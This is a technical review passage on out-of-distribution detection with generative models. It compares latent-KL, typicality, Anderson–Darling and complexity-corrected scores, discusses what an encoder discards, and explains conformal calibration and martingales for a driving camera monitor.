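Zhang and colleagues trained Glow separately on FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. They shuffled 10,000 test images from each dataset, divided them into groups and averaged over five runs. The baseline was the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues, applied to each group's average likelihood. They also changed the contrast of the unfamiliar images until their likelihoods coincided with those of the training data. The table gives the AUROC for groups of five:

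| Training set | Unfamiliar set | Contrast multiplied by | Latent KL | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 1 | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2 | 1.000 | 0.335 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 1 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.3 | 0.843 | 0.284 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 1 | 0.900 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.3 | 0.720 | 0.409 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
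| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.970 | 0.316 |
| FashionMNIST | notMNIST (letters) | 1 | 1.000 | 0.775 |
| FashionMNIST | notMNIST (letters) | 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.250 |

With the contrast unchanged, typicality does slightly better than the latent criterion on all three CIFAR-10 pairs. After the contrast is adjusted, typicality falls below chance, probably because the altered images' likelihoods cluster around the average for familiar images, closer to it than those of most familiar groups. The latent criterion loses some accuracy on three of the five pairs but stays well above chance on all of them. However, the comparison favours the latent criterion, because the contrast factors were chosen to attack the likelihood and nobody tuned a manipulation against the covariance. Rescaling the latent vectors to length √768 also did little harm. On the CIFAR-10 flow, the latent criterion then needed about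 five more images per group to reach the same accuracy.

Among the unaltered datasets, the gap was largest when the flow trained on CelebA was tested on CIFAR-10 (0.996 against 0.072). Zhang and colleagues warn that this comparison may be unfair to typicality, because the flow gave different likelihoods to the training and test portraits.

In another experiment, they gave each class of clothing its own Gaussian in the prior and treated the other nine classes as unfamiliar. In groups of 25, the latent criterion reached at least 0.999 for every class, while typicality was below chance for seven of the ten.

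Much of the accuracy comes from the size of the group. These are the AUROC values of the latent criterion as the group grows:

| Training set | Unfamiliar set | 1 image | 2 images | 4 images | 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.826 | 0.900 | 0.962 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.852 | 0.933 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.690 | 0.863 | 0.985 | 1.000 |

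However, a group score depends on how the inputs are grouped. Every unfamiliar group here contained only unfamiliar inputs, though some mixed two unfamiliar datasets. One unfamiliar image among nine familiar ones would change the mean and covariance much less. The criterion also assumes that the members of a group are drawn independently. Ten consecutive frames from a car's camera are nearly identical, so their latent vectors would cluster together and could look like a shrunken group even on a familiar road.

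CIFAR-10 remained hard to distinguish from CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.541 for single images and only about 0.70 for groups of 200. Zhang and colleagues blame the flow, which didn't generate recognisable images after training on CIFAR-10, so P′ can't have been close to the prior. They argue that one shouldn't expect a detector to work on a failed model. I'm wary of treating that as the whole explanation, because the same flow separated house numbers very well.

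CIFAR-100 also closely resembles CIFAR-10, which weakens the assumption that P and Q are far apart. There was still some signal, since a different statistic, the standard deviation of the correlations between latent dimensions, exceeded 0.90 with groups of 250.

For single images, the baseline was a method by Joan Serrà and colleagues that corrects the likelihood for image complexity, which it measures by how well the image compresses. Zhang and colleagues couldn't reproduce its published results with the official version of Glow, so the comparison depends on which figures one uses. These are for flows trained on CIFAR-10:

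| Unfamiliar set | Complexity correction, as published | Complexity correction, rerun | Latent KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.950 | 0.807 | 0.826 |
| CelebA | 0.863 | 0.621 | 0.852 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.716 | 0.563 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.736 | 0.509 | 0.541 |

The latent criterion scores higher than the rerun baseline in every row, but it beats the baseline's published figures only on TinyImageNet. Its clearest success on single images was with the flow trained on SVHN, where it scored 0.989 on CIFAR-10 and the rerun baseline scored 0.438. When the contrast of the CIFAR-10 images was reduced to 0.12, the scores were close, at 0.725 for the latent criterion and 0.753 for the baseline.

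*Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the paper, gives an average AUROC of 0.981 for groups of five images, compared with 0.646 for typicality. For single images, the average is 0.907.

The group criterion can also be applied to VAEs, using one sample from each input's encoding as the latent vector. The theorem doesn't cover VAEs, because their encoders aren't invertible and can lose the difference between P and Q. On a VAE with 32 latent dimensions trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against ImageNet was 0.540 for groups of 25 and 0.940 for groups of 50. This jump may occur because a covariance matrix estimated from 25 vectors in 32 dimensions is singular. Typicality scored 0.998 with groups of 25.

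### Testing one latent vector for goodness of fit

The criterion reduces a sample to its mean and covariance, whereas a goodness-of-fit test compares the whole sample with the distribution it should have come from. Jiang, Sun and Yu (2022), in *Revisiting flow generative models for Out-of-distribution detection*, project latent vectors onto random directions. The projection of a standard Gaussian onto any direction is a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, so a classical test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, can check each projection. A second version allows for imperfect flows by comparing two samples instead of comparing one sample with the prior. Neither version assumes a particular distribution for the unfamiliar data. According to Bomatter and colleagues, the method is for groups of inputs and doesn't apply directly to single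 inputs.

Bomatter and colleagues' own test, in *The Signal in the Noise*, needs only one image. It uses a continuous flow, a neural network that learns a velocity field gradually carrying Gaussian noise to images. Following the field backwards turns an image into a latent vector of the same size, here 3,072 values. Because the prior's dimensions are independent and identically distributed, one draw from it is also a sample of 3,072 independent draws from a one-dimensional standard Gaussian. The test checks separately whether an image's latent values are independent and whether they follow that Gaussian.

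For the Gaussian shape they use the Anderson–Darling statistic. With the n latent values sorted in ascending order and Φ the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function, it is

A = −n − Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/n] · [ln Φ(zᵢ) + ln(1 − Φ(zₙ₊₁₋ᵢ))]

The statistic rises if the values have the wrong mean, variance or shape, and it gives extra weight to the tails. It averages 1 for samples from a standard Gaussian. The test is quite sensitive because the vector is large. Shifting all 3,072 values by 0.05 would raise the average to about 4.7.

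Testing for independence requires a second statistic, because sorting discards the arrangement of the values. Putting the latent values of a familiar image in ascending order wouldn't change A, though the result would look nothing like noise. Bomatter and colleagues therefore compute the power spectrum, which shows how strongly each frequency is present, and divide its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio is 1 for independent Gaussian values and rises when a repeating or smooth pattern concentrates power in a few frequencies. It doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every value would leave it unchanged but raise A sharply. The two statistics roughly match the split into per-dimension divergence and dependence, although a spectrum can reveal only some kinds of dependence.

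To combine them, the method converts each statistic to its rank among held-out familiar images, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and takes the larger of the two. An image thus scores high if either property fails. The test had the best AUROC on five of six pairs of datasets, where density of states is the method of Morningstar and colleagues in its version for flows:

| Training set | Unfamiliar set | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Latent test |
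|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

The CIFAR-10 flow is weakest on the portraits. Resizing can greatly affect results on this pair of datasets. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the larger portraits to 32 × 32 pixels, because enlarging the smaller images blurs them and makes the datasets trivial to separate. They cite another detector whose AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers switched from enlarging to shrinking.

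The new test does better than the single-image results of Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 against SVHN (0.946 vs. 0.826) and CelebA against CIFAR-10 (0.910 vs. 0.690), but worse on CIFAR-10 against CelebA (0.671 vs. 0.852). We can't tell from these figures which statistic is better, because the two tests also use different flows.

Bomatter and colleagues also tested 19 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images. Their test had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for density of states, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for the likelihood. It did well on JPEG compression (0.97) and snow (0.96), and worst on altered contrast (0.60) and fog (0.64). The Anderson–Darling statistic did better than the spectrum on changes in brightness, but worse on motion blur and pixelation.

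The Anderson–Darling statistic also flags some familiar CIFAR-10 photographs, because large patches of constant background remain visible in the latent vector. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture is the cause. P′ isn't quite the prior, and false alarms will tend to occur on photographs with plain backgrounds.

Setting the threshold on held-out familiar images controls the overall false-alarm rate despite this imperfection. The method uses half of those images to rank the two statistics and the other half to rank their maximum. On CIFAR-10 test images, the measured false-alarm rate closely followed the intended one. The proven guarantee is much looser, allowing a true rate of up to about 20% for an intended rate of 5%, with 5,000 held-out images and 95% confidence.

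Nearly all the computing time goes to running the flow backwards, because the two statistics need little more than a sort and a Fourier transform. Computing likelihoods took about 0.36 seconds per image on the L40S graphics cards used in these experiments. The latent test should be faster because it skips the likelihood, but it still evaluates the network many times per image, whereas a VAE's rate needs only one pass through the encoder.

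## What must hold for the score to detect an unfamiliar input

A latent-divergence score rises on an unfamiliar input only if three conditions hold. The encoder must preserve the feature that distinguishes the input from the training data. It must also map the input away from the region that the reference distribution covers, and that distribution must match where the encodings of familiar inputs lie. VAE training guarantees none of these conditions, but an engineer can check each one separately.

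### What the encoder discards

An encoder that compresses its input loses information, and no choice of divergence or threshold can bring it back. The data-processing inequality makes this precise. Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs and Q that of unfamiliar ones, and let P′ and Q′ be the distributions of latent vectors that the same encoder produces from them. Then

KL(Q′ ‖ P′) ≤ KL(Q ‖ P)

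To see why, consider an input x together with a draw z from its encoding. The pair has density Q(x)q(z|x) if the input is unfamiliar and P(x)q(z|x) if it is familiar. The encoder's factor cancels in the log-ratio, so the divergence between the two distributions of pairs is simply KL(Q ‖ P). One can also think of the pair in the other order, with z first and then x given z, which splits the same total into two parts:

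KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q′ ‖ P′) + mean KL(Q(x|z) ‖ P(x|z))

The last term measures the difference that remains among inputs with the same latent vector, which is lost in encoding. It can't be negative. For a flow it is zero, because z determines x. A VAE detector uses the mean and variance of the encoding instead of a single draw, but these are functions of x, so the inequality also applies to them.

Suppose two features describe a driving scene, the curvature of the road x₁ and the amount of rain x₂, both measured from their training averages. Curvature has variance 1, and rain has variance 0.01 because nearly all the recordings come from dry days. A linear VAE models both features with a fixed noise variance of 0.19. When its training loss is minimised, the model uses a latent dimension for a feature only if the feature's variance exceeds β times the noise variance. At β = 1, it therefore encodes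 curvature but not rain. Every encoding then has mean 0.9x₁ and variance 0.19, and a second latent dimension would stay at the prior.

Now the car drives into heavy rain, with x₂ centred on 1, ten standard deviations above the training average. The divergence between rainy and familiar inputs is 1²/(2 × 0.01) = 50 nats. After encoding it is zero, so every score computed from the latent space has an AUROC of 0.5. Encoding a small amount of x₂ would hardly help. If the encoder's mean were 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂, rain would shift the means by 0.1, while their standard deviation would be 0.9. The divergence would then be only 0.006 nats, and the best possible detector using these means, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would catch about 6% of the rainy scenes.

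The problem is general. A model can drop a feature that barely varies in the training data with little increase in its loss, and unfamiliar inputs often differ in such a feature. Adding latent dimensions may not help. When Rosca and colleagues gave VAEs 1,000 latent variables for coloured digits, the models used only a few. Reconstruction error would work better in the rain example, since the decoder reproduces every scene with average rain and gets the rainy ones visibly wrong.

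With a simulator, an engineer can check whether the encoder registers rain by rendering the same scene with and without it and comparing the two encodings. With recorded data, the engineer can train a small classifier to tell the encodings of ordinary scenes from those of rainy ones. If the classifier succeeds on new examples, the encoder has kept some trace of the rain, so if the score still fails to detect it, there must be another cause. If the classifier fails, the encoder has probably erased the difference, although a stronger classifier might still find it.

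### Where unfamiliar inputs land

Even if the encoder keeps the feature, it may still put unfamiliar inputs among the familiar ones. Rosca and colleagues write the training objective as an average over the data distribution. An input that never occurs in training contributes nothing to that average, so training doesn't directly constrain its encoding.

Suppose that it never rained at all in the training data, so x₂ was always 0. The three encoders below all have variance 0.19 and agree on every dry scene. They therefore have the same training loss. The table gives their rates, in nats, for a road with x₁ = 0.5:

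| Mean of the encoding | No rain (x₂ = 0) | Heavy rain (x₂ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9x₁ | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.9x₁ + 3x₂ | 0.53 | 6.38 |
| 0.9x₁(1 − x₂) | 0.53 | 0.43 |

Rain does not affect the first encoder's output, and the second encoder gives rainy scenes a high score. The third maps every rainy scene to the centre of the prior, where the score is the lowest this encoder can produce, so its AUROC is zero. A single rainy scene therefore looks ordinary, although a group of them would still look unusual because their encodings would all have the same mean.

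In a real network, the architecture, initial weights and optimiser determine which of these cases occurs. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* reports that flows built from coupling layers learn local pixel correlations and general-purpose transformations that aren't specific to the training images. Flows preserve all the information in an image but can still fail to detect unfamiliar ones, so preserving information doesn't determine where a network maps unfamiliar images in latent space. Changing the coupling layers could bias the flow towards learning what the images depict.

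The score also depends on the kind of model. Bomatter and colleagues rely on the fact that a perfect continuous flow produces latent vectors distributed like the prior only if its inputs follow the training distribution. They contrast this with DiffPath, a detector based on diffusion models. Diffusion models can map even unfamiliar images approximately to the noise prior, so a score that compared only the end points would barely distinguish them from familiar ones. DiffPath therefore measures the path an image takes to the prior, including its curvature.

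In a VAE, reconstruction error can sometimes reveal an unfamiliar image x even when the encoder gives it the same latent vector as a familiar image x*. The decoder then returns the same picture for both. If that picture is within a distance r of x*, and x is at least m away from x*, the reconstruction error of x is at least m − r. Huang, He and Lui (2024), in *Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood*, prove a more general detection guarantee. It depends on how separable the two kinds of image are, how well the decoder reconstructs familiar ones, how close together the encoder places the two kinds in latent space, and how quickly the decoder's output changes as the latent vector changes.

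Huang and colleagues' guarantee can hold even when the datasets overlap, because it sets aside a small share of each distribution and measures the gap between what is left. For example, two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 10 overlap everywhere, but removing the 1% of each in the tail nearest the other leaves a gap of 5.35. Huang and colleagues also explain why the latent and reconstruction terms should stay separate. In the likelihood, a highly typical latent vector can offset a poor reconstruction, and an unusually good reconstruction can offset an atypical latent vector. An unfamiliar image that looks ordinary on both terms goes undetected whether they are separate or combined.

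An engineer can check this condition by using the small classifier again. If the classifier separates familiar from unfamiliar encodings but the score doesn't, the encodings contain information that the score doesn't capture. Plotting the means and widths of the encodings separately then helps show whether the unfamiliar ones lie in the reference region, or whether a two-sided threshold or another divergence would detect them.

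### Whether the reference fits the familiar encodings

Even well-separated encodings get misleading scores if the reference distribution has high density where no familiar inputs are encoded, as a standard Gaussian prior often does. Rosca and colleagues sampled latent vectors from the prior and decoded those with low density under the aggregated posterior. The decoded digits had thickened lines, and many of the portraits and photographs had strong white backgrounds. Likelihood isn't a reliable way to detect the problem, since for CelebA and CIFAR-10 the VAEs gave these images a higher likelihood bound than real data.

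A more systematic check is to train a classifier to tell apart samples from the reference and samples from the encodings of held-out familiar inputs. If the reference is perfect, the classifier can do no better than chance. But chance-level accuracy doesn't prove a good fit. Rosca and colleagues found that KL estimates from such classifiers are too low, even when the classifier is trained to optimality.

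A correct false-alarm rate doesn't show that the reference distribution fits well, because the threshold is set using scores from held-out familiar inputs, which already reflect any misfit. Bomatter and colleagues expect an imperfect flow to cause more missed detections rather than more false alarms.

### Limits that apply to every detector

These checks need examples of unfamiliar inputs, or at least a guess at what they look like. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that no detector can avoid this requirement. Unless a score practically determines the input, many different inputs share each of its values, even if the score is computed from perfect knowledge of P. Moving probability between inputs with the same score then gives a new distribution Q that differs from P but has exactly the same distribution of scores, so the detector's AUROC on Q is 0.5.

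In the driving example, the rate depends on the curvature only through x₁². If left and right bends are equally common in training, a route with only left bends can have exactly the same distribution of scores. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the proof with the likelihood of a two-dimensional standard Gaussian. They reflect points from two of the four quadrants into the other two, or rotate every point onto a diagonal line. Neither operation changes a point's distance from the origin, which determines its likelihood, so the distribution of likelihoods stays the same.

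The theorem's Q depends on the score, so a different score might still detect it. For example, a detector using the sign of x₁ could detect the missing right bends. The theorem also applies only to single inputs, and the average curvature of a large group would reveal the change. In practice, an engineer needs to know whether the score misses any unfamiliar inputs that the system is likely to meet.

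Zhang and colleagues also show that when P and Q overlap, some errors are unavoidable and a worse model can detect unfamiliar inputs better than a more accurate one. They treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and trained a smaller model on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fitted the samples less well (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but its AUROC on celebrity portraits was 0.98, against 0.96 for the true density. The best score for a given Q is the ratio of the two densities, and a wrong model can happen to be closer to that ratio than the true density is.

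Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object to densities for a different reason. Densities depend on how the data is represented. A photograph shows the same scene whether a computer stores it as raw pixels or in another reversible form, so a detector with unlimited data should give the same result for both. For a standard Gaussian, the density at 0 is about 3,000 times that at 4. Replacing each value with its percentile makes the distribution uniform, so both points have density 1. A suitable reversible transformation can make the densities follow almost any positive function.

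In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct invertible mappings that leave the overall distribution unchanged but swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier. Two flows can therefore assign the same probability to every image but differ in which of two images has the more ordinary latent vector.

This part of the objection doesn't apply to the KL divergence between an encoding and a reference, because no invertible relabelling of the latent space changes the divergence, even one that swaps points. But relabelling the input and then retraining can change what the encoder keeps. If we record rain in the driving example in units a tenth as large, its variance rises from 0.01 to 1, and the same VAE, retrained with the same noise variance, now gives it a latent dimension. Heavy rain has the value 10 in the new units, and that dimension alone contributes 40.9 nats, so the score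 easily detects heavy rain that it missed completely in the old units.

Le Lan and Dinh assume that every input has positive density under P. Zhang and colleagues reply that no relabelling can bring an outside input into the support of P, the set of inputs P can produce. Le Lan and Dinh counter that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 or SVHN makes their supports overlap. It does, but the overlap can be too small to matter. If two images are ten noise standard deviations apart, the best test confuses their noisy versions about three times in ten million. The stronger reason for caution is that nobody can verify the supports of real image distributions.

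Other work studies whether an algorithm can learn a good detector from data. *Is Out-of-distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) uses the standard definition of probably approximately correct learning, which requires that an algorithm given enough examples come close, with high probability, to the best rule available to it. In ordinary supervised learning, such guarantees can hold whatever distribution the data come from. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), shows that out-of-distribution detection has no such distribution-free guarantee and is learnable only if the set of possible distributions and the set of candidate detectors satisfy special conditions.

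Fang and colleagues note that some assumptions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they give necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in several practical settings. The same reply applies to Zhang and colleagues' result. A driving monitor has to catch only the conditions its designers consider dangerous, such as rain, fog, glare or a dirty lens, rather than every distribution that differs from its training data. The designers can test a score on each of these conditions. They may have missed some hazards, though, and success on the ones they tested is little evidence that the score will detect the others.

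Some methods explicitly model the unfamiliar data. Likelihood ratios, for example, compare the training density with that of a background distribution chosen to represent unfamiliar data. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, by Zhang and Wischik, calls such methods "OOD proxy" and defends the ratio as a principled approach. The latent divergence needs no background distribution, but using it still requires an assumption about unfamiliar data, namely that the encoder preserves what distinguishes it from the training data. Standard benchmarks are a poor test of that assumption because a simple test of linear correlations between pixels can often separate their familiar and unfamiliar images, as *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* found.

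### Training the encoder on artificial outliers

Ordinary training doesn't control where the encoder maps unfamiliar inputs, so one remedy is to train it on substitutes for them. *Detecting Out-of-distribution Samples via Variational Auto-encoder with Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (Ran, Xu and colleagues, 2020) adds Gaussian noise to each training image and treats the noisy copy as an outlier. The VAE trains on the clean images as usual. For the noisy copies, a second KL term pulls the encoding towards a target Gaussian, with a mean taken from the clean image's encoding and a variance set by hand to express uncertainty. The score is an input's divergence from this target, divided by the largest such divergence among the noisy training images.

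The score reached an AUROC of 1.000 on both clothing against digits and CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the likelihood of an ordinary VAE reached 0.035 and 0.057. The reason it works is less clear. When Ran and colleagues swapped the roles, treating noisy images as familiar and clean ones as outliers, the AUROC was again 1.000 on both pairs, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on noise standing in for the unfamiliar data. Their written decision rule labels inputs with low ratios as unfamiliar, but in their results unfamiliar images have higher ratios.

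Noise covers the space around the training data very unevenly. With a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 3,072 pixel values, a noisy copy lies about 5.5 units from the original, but the noise along any direction chosen in advance has a standard deviation of only 0.1. A coherent change of the same total size, such as a uniform shift in brightness, lies about 55 standard deviations from the original along its own direction, so the noisy copies give the encoder almost no examples of it. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian noise doesn't capture the characteristics of real unfamiliar data, and they suggest producing better outliers with a generative adversarial network. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that methods trained on perturbed inputs fail on certain unfamiliar datasets.

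Training on real outliers gives more direct control over what a model detects. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of clothing images and lower that of handwritten digits. Over five runs, the average AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. Although PixelCNN++ has no latent variables, the experiment shows that an architecture can be capable of good detection even when ordinary training doesn't produce it. The test digits came from the same dataset as the training outliers, so the experiment didn't test detection of other unfamiliar images. Detection with an encoder trained on outliers likewise depends on new unfamiliar inputs resembling the training outliers in the features that matter.

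### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A score that detects unfamiliar inputs perfectly would still not show which predictions are wrong. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) fitted a generative model to a classifier's internal features. They found that errors tend to occur where the features have low probability, so they could use low probability as a warning of likely failure. But out-of-distribution data is only one of the three sources of failure they distinguish. The others are ordinary test images that the classifier gets wrong and adversarial examples, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake.

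The warning's usefulness depends on how common each kind of input is. Suppose a car processes 10,000 frames, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and its steering is wrong on 20% of the unfamiliar frames and 2% of the familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector flags all 100 unfamiliar frames, but the steering is right on 80 of them. The detector catches 20 of the 218 steering errors. The other 198 occur on familiar frames, which it correctly does not flag. An alarm is still informative, because an error is ten times as likely on a flagged frame as on an unflagged one.

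How well the score predicts failures also depends on the system's task. In the two-feature example, if rain doesn't affect the steering network, an encoder that responds strongly to rain will produce high scores in rain even though the car steers correctly. If rain does ruin the steering but the encoder discards information about rain, the score will stay low even when the car leaves its lane.

The training data can't determine the correct answer for an unfamiliar input. Zhang and colleagues note that the true distribution of labels given an input is undefined where the training distribution has zero probability. To find out whether predictions are wrong more often at high scores, an engineer has to get correct answers for unfamiliar inputs from another source, such as a simulator or a human driver, and measure the error rate at each score level.

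## Turning the score into a conformal p-value

A latent-divergence score is measured in nats, and a cut-off that suits one model can be useless for another. Conformal calibration replaces the raw score with its rank among the scores of familiar inputs. A threshold on the rank bounds the false-alarm rate, whichever model produced the scores. Detectors normally use a version called inductive conformal anomaly detection, which has four steps:

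1. Split the in-distribution data into a proper training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the model on the proper training set, and settle everything else, such as the reference distribution and the latent dimensions to sum over, without looking at the calibration set.
3. Compute and store the scores of the n calibration inputs.
4. For a new input, count the calibration scores that are at least as large as its own.

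The conformal p-value is then

p = (1 + count) / (n + 1)

and the detector raises an alarm when p ≤ α, where α is the false-alarm rate that the user accepts. Suppose that 12 of 2,000 calibration scores are at least as large as the new one. Then p = 13/2001 = 0.0065, which triggers an alarm at α = 0.01 but not at α = 0.005. A familiar input would rank this high about 0.65% of the time. That isn't the probability that this input is familiar, which also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

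Calibration adds almost nothing to the running time. Finding the count takes about eleven comparisons in a sorted set of 2,000 stored scores.

### Why the false-alarm rate is bounded

The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that reordering the data doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Because the model is fixed before calibration and scores every input the same way, the scores of the calibration inputs and of a new familiar input are exchangeable too.

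Put all n + 1 scores in one list, and let k be the largest whole number that doesn't exceed α(n + 1). The new score counts as at least as large as itself, so 1 + count is the number of scores in the list that are at least as large as the new one. An alarm occurs when that number is k or less. At most k scores in the list can meet this condition, and the new score is equally likely to be in any position, so

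P(p ≤ α) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ α

For n = 2,000 and α = 0.01, k is 20 and the probability is at most 20/2001, or 0.9995%. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022) prove in *iDECODe* that, without ties, p is equally likely to take each of the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), and so on up to 1. The bound is then almost exact.

With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 127 inputs, this is about 0.0078, so a detector using α = 0.005 would never raise an alarm.

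The +1 matters most when the calibration set is small. Without it, the p-value is count/n, so with 127 calibration inputs, a detector that flags values below 0.01 would raise an alarm when the count is 0 or 1. The probability of this for a familiar input is 2/128, or 1.6%, which exceeds the 1% bound. Ramakrishna and colleagues omit the +1 in their β-VAE detector, and so does *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020). With about 2,000 calibration images, the omission hardly changes the false-alarm rate for a single frame, but it causes problems when a detector combines several frames.

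### Any score gets the guarantee

The proof does not depend on what the score measures. If the score were a random number, a detector with α = 0.05 would flag about 5% of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A fully collapsed VAE gives every input a rate of zero, so all the scores tie, every p-value is 1, and the detector flags no inputs. Both detectors satisfy the bound. The choice of encoder, reference and divergence determines only the detection power, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags.

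Calibration also can't improve a poor ranking. Apart from ties, the p-values have the same AUROC as the raw scores. In the driving example where an encoder mapped every rainy scene to the centre of the prior, those scenes would get p-values close to 1.

A two-sided detector can rank |S(x) − m| instead of S(x) if the mean m comes from the training set and not the calibration set. The score can also be random, like a KL divergence estimated by sampling, if each input gets its own independent draws. Kaur and colleagues cover this case because their detector applies randomly chosen transformations to each image.

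### The average guarantee and a particular calibration set

The bound averages over possible calibration sets as well as over new inputs, but an engineer usually calibrates only once. The threshold is then fixed, and its true false-alarm rate depends on which inputs happened to be in the calibration set. If there are no ties, that rate follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For α = 0.05:

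| Calibration inputs | Average false-alarm rate | Standard deviation | Rate exceeded by one calibration set in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.0% | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| 2,000 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| 20,000 | 5.0% | 0.15% | 5.3% |

An engineer with 2,000 calibration inputs would have to set α to about 4.2% to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%.

A shared calibration set also makes the p-values of different inputs dependent. With only one calibration score, p can only be ½ or 1. Two new familiar inputs both get ½ if the calibration score is the smallest of the three scores, which has probability 1/3. If the p-values were independent, the probability would be 1/4. The dependence weakens as the calibration set grows but never disappears. According to *iDECODe*, Bates and colleagues studied the problems that arise when a conformal detector tests many inputs.

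Measured false-alarm rates can exceed α. In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) applied conformal detection to two medical language models, scoring each question by how few neurons they had to switch off to change the answer. For one model, the false-alarm rate stayed at or below α at every level tested, up to 0.5, but for the other, MentaLLaMA, it exceeded α at the higher levels. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the calibration data did not represent the training distribution well enough. Chance variation in the calibration sample could also have caused the excess.

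### Combining p-values over a sequence

Even a valid bound on the false alarm rate can allow too many alarms on video. At 13 frames per second and α = 0.05, a detector could raise 39 false alarms a minute. Detectors for vehicles combine the p-values of several frames so that one unusual frame isn't enough to raise an alarm.

Cai and Koutsoukos use a martingale, which one can picture as the fortune of a gambler who makes only fair bets. The gambler starts with 1 and bets that the p-values will be small. After each p-value, the fortune is multiplied by ε·p^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how aggressive the bet is. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of this factor is

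∫₀¹ ε p^(ε−1) dp = 1

so the bet is fair. As long as the p-values are independent and uniform, the probability that the fortune ever reaches c is at most 1/c, however long the sequence. An alarm at 20 would therefore have at most a 5% chance of ever sounding on familiar data.

The best ε depends on how small the p-values of unfamiliar data are, which nobody knows beforehand. The simple mixture martingale averages over all values:

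M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε

For a single p-value, the integral works out as (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²). Some values are:

| p-values | M |
|---|---|
| One of 0.5 | 0.64 |
| One of 0.01 | 4.45 |
| Two of 0.01 | 25 |
| Twenty of 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Twenty of 0.01 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |

One p-value of 0.01 leaves the fortune well below 20, but two in a row raise it above 20. Because M can grow so fast, implementations work with its logarithm.

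Without the +1, a familiar frame can get a p-value of zero, which makes M infinite. With 2,000 calibration images, a familiar frame scores higher than all of them about once in 2,001 frames, or every two and a half minutes at 13 frames per second. The alarm will then sound unless the software replaces the zero with a small positive number. With the +1, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0005, and one frame with that p-value gives M = 34 on its own.

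### Why video frames break the guarantee

Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so their p-values are far from independent. If 20 frames in a row show the same familiar but slightly unusual view and all get a p-value of 0.05, M reaches about 12 million. If the p-values were independent, the chance of M getting that high on familiar data would be at most one in 12 million. But if each stretch of 20 frames shares a single p-value, that p-value is 0.05 or lower in about one stretch in 20, and the martingale counts the same evidence 20 times.

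Cai and Koutsoukos saw a mild version of this effect in one familiar episode. Their VAE reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly, so the p-values dropped and the martingale rose until the car had passed the sign.

To address this, they compute M over a short sliding window. They assume that the camera takes frames much faster than the scene changes, so the frames in a window differ mainly through random disturbances and noise and are roughly exchangeable. They acknowledge that the p-values may still be neither independent nor uniform.

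Exchangeability among the frames would not be enough to restore the guarantee, because the frames must also be exchangeable with the calibration data. Twenty copies of one image are exchangeable with one another, but they don't behave like 20 images drawn from the whole calibration set. A short window limits how many times the detector counts the same evidence and lets the martingale recover after an odd view has passed.

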